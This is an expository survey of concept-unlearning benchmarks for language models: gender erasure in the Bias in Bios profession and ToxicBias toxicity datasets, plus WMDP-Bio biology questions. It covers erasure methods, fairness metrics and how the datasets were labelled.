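# Benchmarks for concept unlearning in language models: gender in profession prediction, gender in toxicity prediction, and biological-weapon questions

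## What concept unlearning is and how it is scored

Concept unlearning means trying to change a language model so that it no longer has, reveals or uses a chosen concept, while its other abilities stay the same. The concept can be a social attribute such as gender, which an employer who screens applications with a language model may not want to affect the result. It can also be dangerous knowledge, such as the laboratory methods behind a biological weapon. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by training on an enormous number of examples. It stores what it learns in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

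Researchers usually test an unlearning method by asking the changed model two kinds of question, one that it should still answer well and one on which it should now do no better than guessing. In three common tests, the model should still predict a profession from a biography, judge whether a comment is toxic, or answer ordinary science questions, while doing no better than guessing on gender in the first two and on dangerous biology in the third. All three tests get the same kind of score, but they probably measure different things, mainly because the wording of a biography usually reveals the person's gender, while the answer to a biology question has to come from the model.

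### Removing a record and removing a concept

Unlearning research began with privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, but a company may already have trained a model on it. *In-Context Unlearning* (Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, 2023) illustrates the problem with an invented record containing Alice's name, her net worth, her zip code and the label "Positive". Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves as if it had never trained on that record. In principle, somebody could check this by training a second model without the record and comparing the two. This is far too expensive for a large model, but the definition of success is still clear.

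A concept has no such list of records. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka et al., 2025) points out that what a model has learned about a person or an event is spread over many training texts, and it is often unclear which texts are responsible. Gender is a more extreme case because it marks nearly every text about people. Training a comparison model without it would mean throwing out a large part of the language. Researchers therefore have no reference model to aim at, so they test behaviour instead.

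The purposes differ too. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) links removing data influence to intellectual property, and removing a capability to safety. It cites an earlier attempt to remove Harry Potter from a model, which aimed to stop the model producing Harry Potter content whether it had learned it from the novels, blog posts or the news. *MPSelectTune* (Nag, Das and colleagues, 2026) calls erasing personal information "information unlearning" and places all three of the tests above under concept unlearning.

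### The working terms

Suppose a biography reads, "She trained in Boston and has performed more than two thousand heart operations." In this example, the *main task*, which the model should still do well after unlearning, is to identify the profession as "surgeon". The *concept task*, which the model should fail after unlearning, is to identify the person's gender as "female". *Concept accuracy* is the share of correct answers on the concept task.

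The *forget set* is the data that specify what to remove, and the *retain set* is the data that specify what to keep. In the biography case, both sets contain the same texts, with gender labels in the forget set and profession labels in the retain set. In the biology case, the two sets contain different texts. The forget set need not resemble the test questions. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the biology forget set from research papers and held back the test questions, because they wanted methods that remove a whole field of knowledge from a limited sample of it. Their retain set was general encyclopedia text.

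*Chance level* is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two balanced labels and 25% for four answer options. When the labels are unbalanced, it is the share of the most common label. For example, if 60 of 100 biographies describe men, answering "male" every time scores 60%. Unlearning aims for chance level, and a lower score is no better, because a model that gave the wrong gender every time would score 0%, but anyone could recover the right answer by reversing the model's.

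A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, the lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. It shows what information those vectors hold. A model might keep knowledge but leave it out of its answers, so at every layer Li and colleagues trained a four-way probe on half of their questions and tested it on the other half.

### Three things "removed" can mean

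In its weakest sense, concept unlearning means that the model does not *use* the concept. For example, its guess at a person's profession stays the same whether the biography has "she" or "he". *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from internal vectors, notes that "use" is often vague but gives a necessary condition for it. A model uses a concept only if its outputs carry information about that concept.

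A second meaning is that no classifier can *read* the concept from the model's internal vectors. The technical name is guardedness, and it always refers to some family of classifiers: the vectors guard gender if nothing in the family predicts it better than a constant guess would. For linear classifiers, which score a text by a weighted sum of the numbers in its vector, *LEACE* contains a proof that this holds exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept,

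E[X | woman] = E[X | man],

where X is the vector. Roughly, a linear classifier gives the average woman and the average man the same score when their average vectors coincide, and under the usual training losses it then cannot beat a constant. If the family of classifiers is rich enough compared with the model, unreadable also implies unused. The reverse does not follow, since a model can carry gender in its vectors and ignore it when it picks a profession.

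The third and most demanding meaning is that the knowledge is *absent from the weights*. *SoK*, a review of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), divides methods by whether they aim for this. Removal-intended methods try to eliminate what the model has stored, which requires changing the weights. Suppression-intended methods restrict the model's output and accept that it may still hold the material. *SoK* suggests that complying with data protection law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge.

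The surgeon's biography contains the word "she", and no change to the model's weights can delete it from the input. A method could break the link between "she" and women, but the model would then presumably also lose track of who is who in ordinary prose. Another method could remove the gender signal somewhere between the input and the answer, which is the second meaning of removal. A third could leave the signal alone and train the model to answer the gender question at random. Concept accuracy falls to 50% in all three cases.

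The weights hold general knowledge about gender, including stereotypes such as the association of nurses with women. Concept accuracy is a poor measure of them. A model with no stereotypes would still answer "female" correctly by reading the text, and a model that answers the gender question at random might still use "she" to guess the profession.

Yamashita and colleagues define concept unlearning so that an output counts as a failure only if it adds a fact about the target that the prompt did not already contain. They restrict the definition to facts about named things, such as who defeated Voldemort, but if it is extended to biographies, a model that reads "she" and answers "female" has not failed. A multiple-choice question about how to modify a virus, by contrast, gives the model only the question and four options. Apart from lucky guesses and hints in the wording, the correct choice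 depends on what the model has stored, so in this case it makes sense to ask whether the knowledge is gone from the weights.

There is a further complication when the main task and the concept correlate, as profession and gender do. Imagine a balanced set of biographies in which 30% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses. Guess "woman" for every nurse and "man" for everybody else, and you are right about 30% of the women and 95% of the men, or 62.5% overall, without having looked at anything except the profession. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the general formula for two-valued labels. Knowing the task label alone yields a score of

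1/2 + |β|/2,

where β is the difference between the two groups in how often the task label applies (0.25 in the nurse example). Their score is the probability that a random member of one group ranks above a random member of the other, with ties counting half; in a balanced set like this one it equals the accuracy. So a model that names professions perfectly and scores 50% on gender is giving away less in its gender answer than in its profession answer. That is a fine result if the aim was to stop it reporting gender. It cannot mean that its outputs carry no information about gender.

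He and colleagues, who work with image vectors, also prove that the conflict applies to the internal vectors. An eraser can equalise the average vectors of women and men across the whole dataset, or separately among nurses and among everybody else. When profession and gender correlate, it cannot do both without also destroying the linear signal for the profession, because the average for women mixes the nurse and non-nurse averages in different proportions from the average for men. A linear probe for gender can therefore perform at chance over the whole dataset while gender is still readable among the nurses.

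### The families of methods

**Representation erasure** edits the internal vectors without changing the rest of the model. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) introduced R-LACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover gender from the vectors while learning which few directions to delete so that the predictor fails. *LEACE* instead uses a formula to find the smallest edit that fully protects against linear classifiers. Non-linear classifiers are harder to protect against. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) found that one could still predict gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. They extended R-LACE's approach to non-linear classifiers using kernels (functions that measure similarity between vectors), but protecting against classifiers that used one kernel did not protect against those that used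 others. These methods now serve mostly as older baselines, partly because a prompted model's answers depend heavily on how the prompt is built.

Some unlearning methods use examples in the prompt and need no access to the model's weights. For in-context unlearning (ICUL), Pawelczyk and colleagues start the prompt with the records to forget, with their labels changed so that Alice's "Positive" becomes "Neutral", and then add correctly labelled examples. The review *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) notes that the underlying knowledge remains intact. Anyone who can send the model a different prompt gets its original behaviour.

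**Fine-tuning** means further training that changes a model's weights. SKU (Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning), from *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024), first trains the model to become more harmful, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Nag and colleagues also fine-tune, using prompts that ask for the main answer and the concept answer together.

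**Shifting activations** also changes the weights, but the training targets the model's internal vectors (the activations) rather than its answers. In CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning), Li and colleagues compute the difference between the model's vectors for the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a given topic. They then train the model to shift its vectors for hazardous text in the novice direction, while a penalty discourages changes to its vectors for harmless text. Its successor, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), keeps this two-part design and is a standard baseline in later papers. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression even though it changes the weights, so a change to the weights does not prove removal.

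### The common score

Nag and colleagues describe the usual format, in which main-task accuracy should be high, concept accuracy should be near chance, and the model should lose little accuracy on MMLU. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used set of four-option exam questions on many subjects, including college biology, virology and computer security. It is included to detect methods that make a model forget by damaging it, since a model that outputs nonsense would also have concept accuracy near chance.

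All three numbers are necessary because it is easy to score well on any one of them alone. For instance, leaving the model untouched gives perfect retention. None of the three directly measures whether the model uses the concept in the main task, so Nag and colleagues add a spuriousness score, which measures how much accuracy the model loses on cases that break the usual pairing, such as male nurses.

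MMLU is also a coarse check, because its average covers so many subjects that it can hide a large loss in one of them. The most likely losses are in subjects close to the forgotten material, such as virology in the biology case. Kale and Harris (2026) object in *ConceptGuard* that benchmarks of this kind test harmful questions and general ability separately, so a model can score well by suppressing a whole topic. They prefer to remove harmful uses of a concept and keep the benign ones, and they pair each harmful request with a harmless one on the same concept. Their argument concerns dual-use knowledge, but there is a similar gap for gender, since MMLU might well not detect damage to a model's grasp of pronouns.

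Each of the three datasets supplies the concept task for this format, and two also supply the main task. Bias in Bios (2019) contains biographies labelled by profession, the main task, and by gender, the concept. It has two genders and, in the version that Nag and colleagues use, 28 professions. ToxicBias (2022) contains online comments labelled as toxic or non-toxic, the main task, and by one of two genders, the concept. WMDP-Bio (2024), the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues, consists of four-option questions and has no main task, so Nag and colleagues use general science questions from SciQ. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Bio and, if the genders are balanced, 50% on the two gender tasks.

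## Gender in profession prediction and the Bias in Bios dataset

Recruiters often read people's websites to work out their professions, and software could do this for them. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of online biographies to test whether such software would recognise women's professions as reliably as men's. Other researchers have since used the biographies to test methods that erase gender from a model's vectors. A method can do well at erasing gender but badly at making the software equally reliable for women and men, or the reverse.

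### Building the dataset

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for English lines that begin with two capitalised words (probably a name), followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title. They kept 28 frequent occupations and merged some variants, so that an economics professor counts as a professor. Removing duplicates left 397,340 biographies, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words). Professors are by far the largest group, with 118,400 biographies, and rappers are the smallest, with 1,406.

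The first sentence of each biography supplies the profession label, so the researchers removed that sentence before prediction. One example begins "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." The classifier must predict "nurse" from the rest of the text, which mentions her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support.

The gender label comes from the pronouns in each biography. People typically write these biographies about themselves in the third person, so "she" or "he" probably matches how they identify, although the researchers could not be sure who wrote each text.

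Some of the pages have since gone offline, and the copies in use differ slightly. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) used 393,423 biographies, while LabHC's copy of *Bias in Bios* on Hugging Face has 396,189. In the LabHC copy, 53.9% of the biographies describe men, so chance level for gender is about 54% rather than 50%. Chance level for profession is about 30%, the share of professors.

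### The true positive rate gap

The true positive rate is the share of people in a profession whom the classifier assigns to that profession. For gender g and profession y,

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y),

where Y is the person's real profession, Ŷ is the predicted one and G is the person's gender. The true positive rate gap is the difference between women and men:

Gap(y) = TPR(woman, y) − TPR(man, y).

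A negative gap means that the classifier misses a larger share of the women.

Women are 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The simplest classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained, which only records which words occur in a text, recognised 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, a gap of −16.5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 surgeons, it would find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men. Women would be 11.6% of the surgeons it found, so a recruiter who relied on it would start with a pool that had a smaller share of women than the profession does.

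This happens whenever the rarer gender in a profession also has the lower true positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the ratio of women to men among the correct predictions equals their original ratio multiplied by TPR(woman, y) / TPR(man, y). For surgeons the multiplier is 0.545 / 0.71, or about 0.77.

Other professions tend to show the same pattern as surgeons. De-Arteaga and colleagues also trained a classifier on averaged word vectors and a recurrent neural network, which reads the text word by word. Across the 28 professions, the correlation between the gap and the share of women was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier. All three classifiers tended to miss people whose gender was rare in their profession. The researchers then simulated a series of hiring rounds in which the people the classifier recognised in one round became the candidates for the next, and the gender imbalance grew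 over time.

"Bias in Bios" also tested directly whether the classifiers used gender, by deleting first names and swapping pronouns and titles for those of the other gender. The predicted profession changed for 5.5% of biographies with the word-occurrence classifier, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the neural network. Some changes followed obvious stereotypes. The word-occurrence classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally labelled 14.7% of them as models.

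### Deleting names and pronouns

One remedy is to "scrub" the text by deleting words that reveal gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed each person's first name and eleven other words, such as "she", "his" and "mrs", and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps narrowed, but the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

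The scrubbed biographies still contained information about gender. The test used equal numbers of women and men from each of the 21 professions with at least 1,000 biographies of each gender, so chance accuracy was exactly 50% and a classifier could not do better by guessing "woman" for every nurse. The word-occurrence classifier predicted gender correctly for 65.5% of the scrubbed biographies, and the neural network for 68.2%.

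The network gives each word a weight for how much it contributes to the prediction. When the network predicted gender, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently had the largest total weights. These words are proxies for gender. For example, "husband" is neither a name nor a pronoun, but it usually points to a female subject. A profession classifier trained on scrubbed text put more weight on such words than one trained on the full text. It did so even for professions with little or no gap, so a classifier can use gender even where the gap is small or absent.

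Deleting more words helps, up to a point. In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) deleted the 75 words whose vectors lay closest to "he" and "she", then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on the remaining text. The difference in true positive rates shrank for every occupation. But so many words correlate with gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it infeasible to delete them all. Some of these words also describe the job. If a physician's biography mentions women because she specialises in their health, deleting the word removes evidence about her profession as well as her gender.

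### From a fairness dataset to an erasure benchmark

*Null It Out* instead edits the vectors that a model computes from the text. Its method, INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection), trains a linear classifier to predict gender, removes the direction in the vectors that the classifier relies on, and repeats. With averaged word vectors, the correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.896 to 0.425, compared with 0.71 after scrubbing, even though every "she" and "husband" was still in the text. With BERT vectors, INLP used 300 classifiers, and profession accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

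Like other linear methods, INLP does not stop non-linear classifiers from recovering gender. In a separate test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender dropped from 100% to 49.3% after erasure, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Most later work has tried to prevent this.

Researchers now usually run each biography through a frozen language model once and store the resulting vector. They use the gender labels to fit an erasure method that edits the vectors. They then train one new classifier to predict gender from the edited vectors and another to predict profession, and plot the two accuracies against each other. Ideally, gender accuracy falls to about 54% while profession accuracy stays the same. The classifiers have to be new because a gender classifier trained on the original vectors might fail merely because the vectors had changed, even if they still encoded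 gender.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, improved this design. They measured both accuracies at every stage of erasure, which gives a curve instead of a single point, and for gender they reported the best result among several non-linear classifiers. They also separated supervised erasure, where the method may use the profession labels, from unsupervised erasure, where it may not. This distinction is important for a fair comparison because a supervised method can use the labels to preserve the information needed to predict profession later.

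Their own method, Obliviator, has supervised and unsupervised versions. It trains a small network to edit the vectors to reduce their statistical dependence on gender, measured by HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion). With suitable settings, HSIC is zero only if the edited vectors and gender are independent. Other terms in the objective reward the network for keeping the edited vectors dependent on the original ones and, in the supervised version, on the profession labels. The method works in rounds, between which it rearranges the vectors to make the useful information easier to keep. In the unsupervised test on frozen BERT vectors, the best earlier method could not bring gender prediction closer than 8 points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance.

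### The October 2026 results

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replaced most of this machinery with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress a vector and then rebuild it. The encoder e turns the original vector x into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder d rebuilds x from that code together with the gender label c. Training minimises

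average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector. The second penalises any dependence between the code and gender, and λ sets its weight. Because the decoder also receives the gender label, the encoder can drop gender from the code without increasing the first term. Dropping any other information makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. The fresh classifiers receive the code as the edited vector.

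There is a short argument for why this is the right objective. Write X for the original vector, Z for the code and C for gender. If Z is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The left side is how much information the code keeps about the original vector. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once you know the gender, and no erasure method can change it. The second is the uncertainty that remains once you know both the gender and the code. Rebuilding the vector more accurately reduces this second term, which directly increases the information the code keeps. Obliviator instead rewards a high HSIC between the new and old vectors, and Simai and colleagues prove that this does not always have the same effect.

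The method was tested on frozen vectors from four language models. The table gives each method's profession accuracy at roughly equal gender accuracy. Chance accuracy for gender is 53.7%.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | about 56% unsupervised, 61% supervised |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
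| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

The autoencoder beat supervised Obliviator without using the profession labels that Obliviator had. It also beat the other five methods in the comparison. LEOPARD does not use profession labels either. According to Akbari and colleagues, INLP, kSAL and KRaM can run with or without them, while FaRM can use them only if the language model is also fine-tuned, so it cannot use them on frozen vectors.

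This is a large improvement, but erasure still lowers profession accuracy. Before erasure, classifiers predicted the profession with 80.5% accuracy from BERT vectors, 84.8% from DeepSeek vectors and 83.4% from Llama vectors, so the losses are about 6, 9 and 2 points. The Llama loss is the smallest partly because that erasure is incomplete, with gender accuracy still 9 points above chance. When Simai and colleagues lengthened training on BERT vectors from 200 to 500 passes through the data, gender accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.7%, but profession accuracy also fell, from 76.3% to 72.3%.

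The researchers ran every method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. This treats the methods alike, but the absolute scores are probably slightly better than someone would get by training the autoencoder once. Their gender test was fairly demanding, because they trained a network with five hidden layers three times and kept its highest score. Three other kinds of classifier scored between 54.3% and 56.8% on gender, so the result does not depend on one weak probe. It is harder to say whether any set of probes can establish that a concept is gone.

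### Why erasing gender can cost profession accuracy

Few professions in the dataset have equal numbers of women and men, so a person's profession is a clue to their gender. If the edited vectors carry no information about gender, any classifier that relies on them must assign each profession to the same share of women as of men, and so must make mistakes where the real shares differ.

In the earlier example, half the people are women and half are men, and 30% of the women and 5% of the men are nurses. If the classifier labels the same share q of each group as nurses, it misclassifies at least |0.30 − q| of the women and |0.05 − q| of the men. These two shares add up to at least 0.25 for any q. Since the groups are the same size, the classifier gets at least 12.5% of the biographies wrong.

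*Null It Out* contains a controlled experiment on the same effect. The main task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the concept to erase was the writer's dialect, a stand-in for race. When both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, erasing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy from 76% to 75%. When one dialect made up 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones, erasing dialect reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%.

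Results in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) allow a rough estimate of how many biographies a profession classifier must get wrong once gender information is erased. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained a classifier on unedited BERT vectors and compared the shares of women and men it assigned to each profession. The absolute differences add up to 0.57 over all 28 professions. Half of this sum, 0.285, is the share of women who would need a different prediction for the two distributions to match. If the real professions differ by about as much, and women are 46% of the dataset, then a classifier with no information about gender has to get about 0.46 × 0.285, or 13%, of the biographies wrong.

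That puts the maximum accuracy after erasing gender at about 87%, above the 80% that classifiers reach on unedited BERT vectors. So the correlation between gender and profession does not by itself force accuracy below 80%. Even the best erasure method might still lower accuracy, because the classifier's ordinary mistakes may add to those that erasing gender makes unavoidable. But the 87% maximum suggests that much of the loss comes from how a particular model mixes gender and profession in its vectors.

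Akbari and colleagues similarly concluded from their own experiments that the trade-off between erasing gender and preserving profession accuracy reflects what a model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. When they used supervised Obliviator to erase gender, profession accuracy fell only mildly with DeepSeek vectors and more with BERT vectors. I would put less weight on the word "mild", since Simai and colleagues ran Obliviator on vectors from the same DeepSeek model and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 70% at best. Still, Simai and colleagues' own method did better on the same vectors, so at least part of Obliviator's loss was avoidable.

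Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees assume everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. When it isn't, perfect erasure and perfect preservation can't both be achieved. They simulated data with three hidden quantities and varied how strongly one of them depended on the concept. A probe for the concept performed at chance at every level of dependence. The two independent quantities were almost fully preserved, but the third was gradually lost as its dependence on the concept increased.

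### Readable gender and the gap are separate measurements

The erasure test pools all the biographies, while the true positive rate gap compares women and men in the same profession. In the nurse example, suppose a classifier labels 5% of the women and 5% of the men as nurses. It passes the erasure test because gender can't be predicted from its answers. Yet it could recognise every male nurse and at most one in six female nurses, a gap of −83 points. Conversely, a classifier that named every profession correctly would have no gap, even if gender could be predicted from its vectors.

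In practice, too, reducing one of the two can leave the other almost unchanged. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on several versions of the biographies. In one version they dropped biographies until each profession had as many women as men. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained about as easy to read from the vectors as before. They then froze those vectors and retrained only the final classification layer on the original data, and the correlation rose back to 0.70. Scrubbing made gender much harder to read but reduced the correlation only to 0.70.

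Even the gap does not always shrink when the data is balanced. Baksi and colleagues found that balancing made no difference to BERT. They had removed the pronouns first, and they measured a ratio of true positive rates instead of a correlation, but it is unclear whether either choice explains the disagreement.

Erasure results follow the same pattern, but less closely. LEOPARD, Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, keeps a chosen number of dimensions of the BERT vectors, picked so that women's and men's vectors have nearly the same distribution. A two-stage version first applies a linear erasure. The gap in the table is the root mean square over all professions, which measures its typical size regardless of direction.

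| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 0.073 |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 0.065 |
| LEOPARD, one stage, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% | 0.066 |
| LEOPARD, two stages, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |

All four methods cut the gap by about half, so erasing gender tends to help. But the method that hid gender best, two-stage LEOPARD, left the largest gap. Some of the improvement may also come from general damage to the vectors. Profession accuracy fell by more than 24 points with every method, and this alone could shrink the gap, since a classifier that got every profession wrong would have a gap of zero.

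Researchers should therefore report both measurements, but often they don't. About a third of the papers on gender bias reviewed in *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured bias only in the model's internal vectors. The gap has a clearer meaning for the people affected, because a program that filters job applications with such a gap overlooks qualified women. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. tested whether erasure makes classifiers fairer, but they used tweets, which leaves open how far the two newest methods close the gap on the biographies.

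### Limits of the dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from the pronouns "she" and "he", so the dataset has only two genders. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who fit neither label. The method also relies on English pronouns and would not work in a language whose pronouns do not mark gender.

People with a web biography that opens "X is a Y" are not a random sample of workers. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this unlikely to undermine their findings, which seems right for the claim that classifiers can widen an existing imbalance. The sampling matters more for erasure scores, because both chance level and the unavoidable loss from erasure depend on how many women and men the dataset has in each profession. A 6-point loss on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about the loss on real job applications.

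Common Crawl is also a standard source of training text for language models, so a model may have been trained on some of these biographies, including the sentence that states the profession.

Finally, the erasure results concern stored vectors from fairly small and old models, and the edited vectors go to a separate classifier. The language model itself therefore doesn't have to keep working after the edit, as it would with the prompted models that Nag and colleagues test on these biographies. Simai and colleagues did put rebuilt vectors back into a working model, Llama-2-7B, to switch gender instead of erasing it. When they replaced the vector at every step of text generation, the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely it is under the original model, rose from 2.28 to 8.97.

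## Gender in toxicity prediction and the ToxicBias dataset

Many websites receive too many comments for people to read, so they use software to find the toxic ones. The software can learn the wrong cues from its training data. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives the example of models trained on tweets labelled "sexist" or "normal", which may class "You are a good woman" as sexist. Nag and colleagues use ToxicBias to test whether a language model can judge toxicity without using gender. ToxicBias is harder to interpret than Bias in Bios because few of its comments concern gender, and its published labels record which group a comment attacks, not whether a person is male or female.

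### The Jigsaw comments

The text comes from Civil Comments, a commenting system for news sites. The system shut down at the end of 2017, and about two million of its public comments were released. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sponsored human ratings of the comments and used the rated comments in a 2019 machine-learning competition.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes how raters labelled each comment "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave the conversation. Raters also answered questions about particular kinds of toxicity, such as insults, threats and attacks on an identity. According to *Civil Comments*, an archived copy of the competition's description, each score is the fraction of raters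 who saw that quality in the comment. The competition treated comments with a score of 0.5 or more as toxic, which was about 8% of them.

For 450,000 of the comments, raters also recorded which identities the text mentions. The question about gender was "What genders are referenced in the comment?" and the options were male, female, transgender and other. Of the 44,484 comments that mention men, 15.0% are toxic, compared with 13.7% of the 53,429 that mention women.

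Borkan and colleagues state clearly that people assigned the toxicity scores, although *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) attributes them to the Perspective API, Jigsaw's automatic classifier. The source matters because people disagree, and only a few rated each comment. Hugging Face's *Toxic Conversation*, a copy of the data, lists ten raters per comment, but the first example in another copy, Hugging Face's *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, has only four.

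With so few raters, scores near 0.5 are partly luck. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a comment an identity attack, so its score should be 0.4. Ten randomly chosen raters would still give it a score of 0.5 or higher 37% of the time, and four raters would do so 52% of the time.

### From Jigsaw to ToxicBias

Sahoo, Gupta and Bhattacharyya (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Social Bias in Toxic Language Datasets*, looked for comments that express a prejudice about a social group by keeping only Jigsaw comments with an identity-attack score of at least 0.5. (They mistakenly describe the source as Wikipedia comments.) Two annotators then labelled each comment as biased or neutral. For each biased comment, they added a category, the group it targets and the stereotype it implies. For a comment calling Islam a violent cult, the category is religion, the target is Muslims and the implied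 stereotype is that Muslims are violent.

The finished dataset has 5,409 comments, which Sahoo and colleagues split into training, development and test sets.

| Label or category | All comments | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 4,325 | 519 |
| Neutral | 1,084 | 131 |
| Race | 2,202 | 252 |
| Religion | 1,573 | 196 |
| LGBTQ | 576 | 82 |
| Gender | 358 | 41 |
| Politics | 218 | 26 |

The categories add up to more than 4,325 because some comments have several. Gender is the second smallest, with under 7% of the dataset.

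Sahoo and colleagues measured agreement between the annotators on the first 2,500 comments and report a Cohen's kappa of 64.3, or 0.643 on the usual scale. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both annotators call 80% of comments biased, they will agree on 68% of all comments by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.643 then means they agreed on about 89% of comments and disagreed on roughly one in nine. An expert settled the disagreements.

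Some comments are hard for anyone to label. In one, the commenter quotes a politician as saying that Mexicans are rapists and drug dealers. The commenter may not believe it, but Sahoo and colleagues label such comments as biased because they think repeating the statement is just as harmful. Another comment reads "Is that the white kind?" Without the rest of the conversation, nobody can tell whether "white" is a colour or a race. The researchers label comments like this as neutral.

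Kappa also can't detect errors that both annotators share. Both were Asian men aged 23 to 26, and the expert was an Asian woman with a postgraduate degree in sociology. Sahoo and colleagues note that the dataset is oriented towards Western culture, so the annotators may have missed some references or read them differently from the people in the original discussion.

### Whose gender?

In Bias in Bios, gender means the gender of the person the biography describes. A comment has no such obvious subject. Suppose a man writes to a woman, "Ask your brother to park the car, because women can't." The author and the brother are male, while the person addressed and the group attacked are female, so either label can be correct, depending on whose gender it describes.

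Other datasets separate some of these meanings. The Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification dataset, as described on the dataset-hosting site DagsHub, distinguishes the gender of the speaker, the person spoken to and the person spoken about.

The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) cites an earlier experiment in which adding the writer's gender improved a model's performance. But the Jigsaw data do not include the writer's gender, and a short comment often gives no hint of it. The lack of information about writers also made the ToxicBias annotation harder, since whether some comments are offensive depends on who wrote them.

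The Jigsaw columns for male and female record whom a comment mentions, while the ToxicBias target label records whom it attacks, and the two often differ. For example, a comment that accuses a religion of mistreating girls mentions girls but attacks the religion. Sahoo and colleagues count 586 comments in ToxicBias under the identity term "female" but only 358 in the gender category, even though that category covers attacks on both women and men.

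Any version with only two gender labels also discards information. The survey suggests that Jigsaw is probably the only toxicity dataset with more inclusive gender labels. Of its 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, 21.3% are toxic, a higher share than for comments that mention men or women.

### The labels in the unlearning test

Nag and colleagues ask the model to label each comment as "Toxic" or "Non-Toxic" and as "Male" or "Female". ToxicBias, as Sahoo and colleagues describe it, has neither pair of labels, and Nag and colleagues do not explain how they derived these labels.

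The benchmark cannot have used the simplest conversion of ToxicBias, which would relabel "biased" as "toxic" and "neutral" as "non-toxic" and use the target group as the gender label. Neutral comments have no target, so every comment with a gender label would be toxic and the main task would have only one answer.

The three comments in Nag and colleagues' sample prompt are more informative about where the gender labels came from. One accuses Muslims of violence against gay people and girls, and another criticises the Mormon church's response to a girl who said she was gay. Both are labelled toxic and female. The third mocks a clergyman for his sexual behaviour and is labelled non-toxic and male. In all three, the gender label fits a person the comment mentions, while the target, if there is one, seems to be a religion or its clergy. Nag and colleagues therefore probably took gender from the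 Jigsaw columns or had someone annotate it again.

"Non-toxic" probably stands for "neutral". The comment about the clergyman needed an identity-attack score of at least 0.5 to be included in ToxicBias, and raters who see an identity attack will usually call the comment toxic as well.

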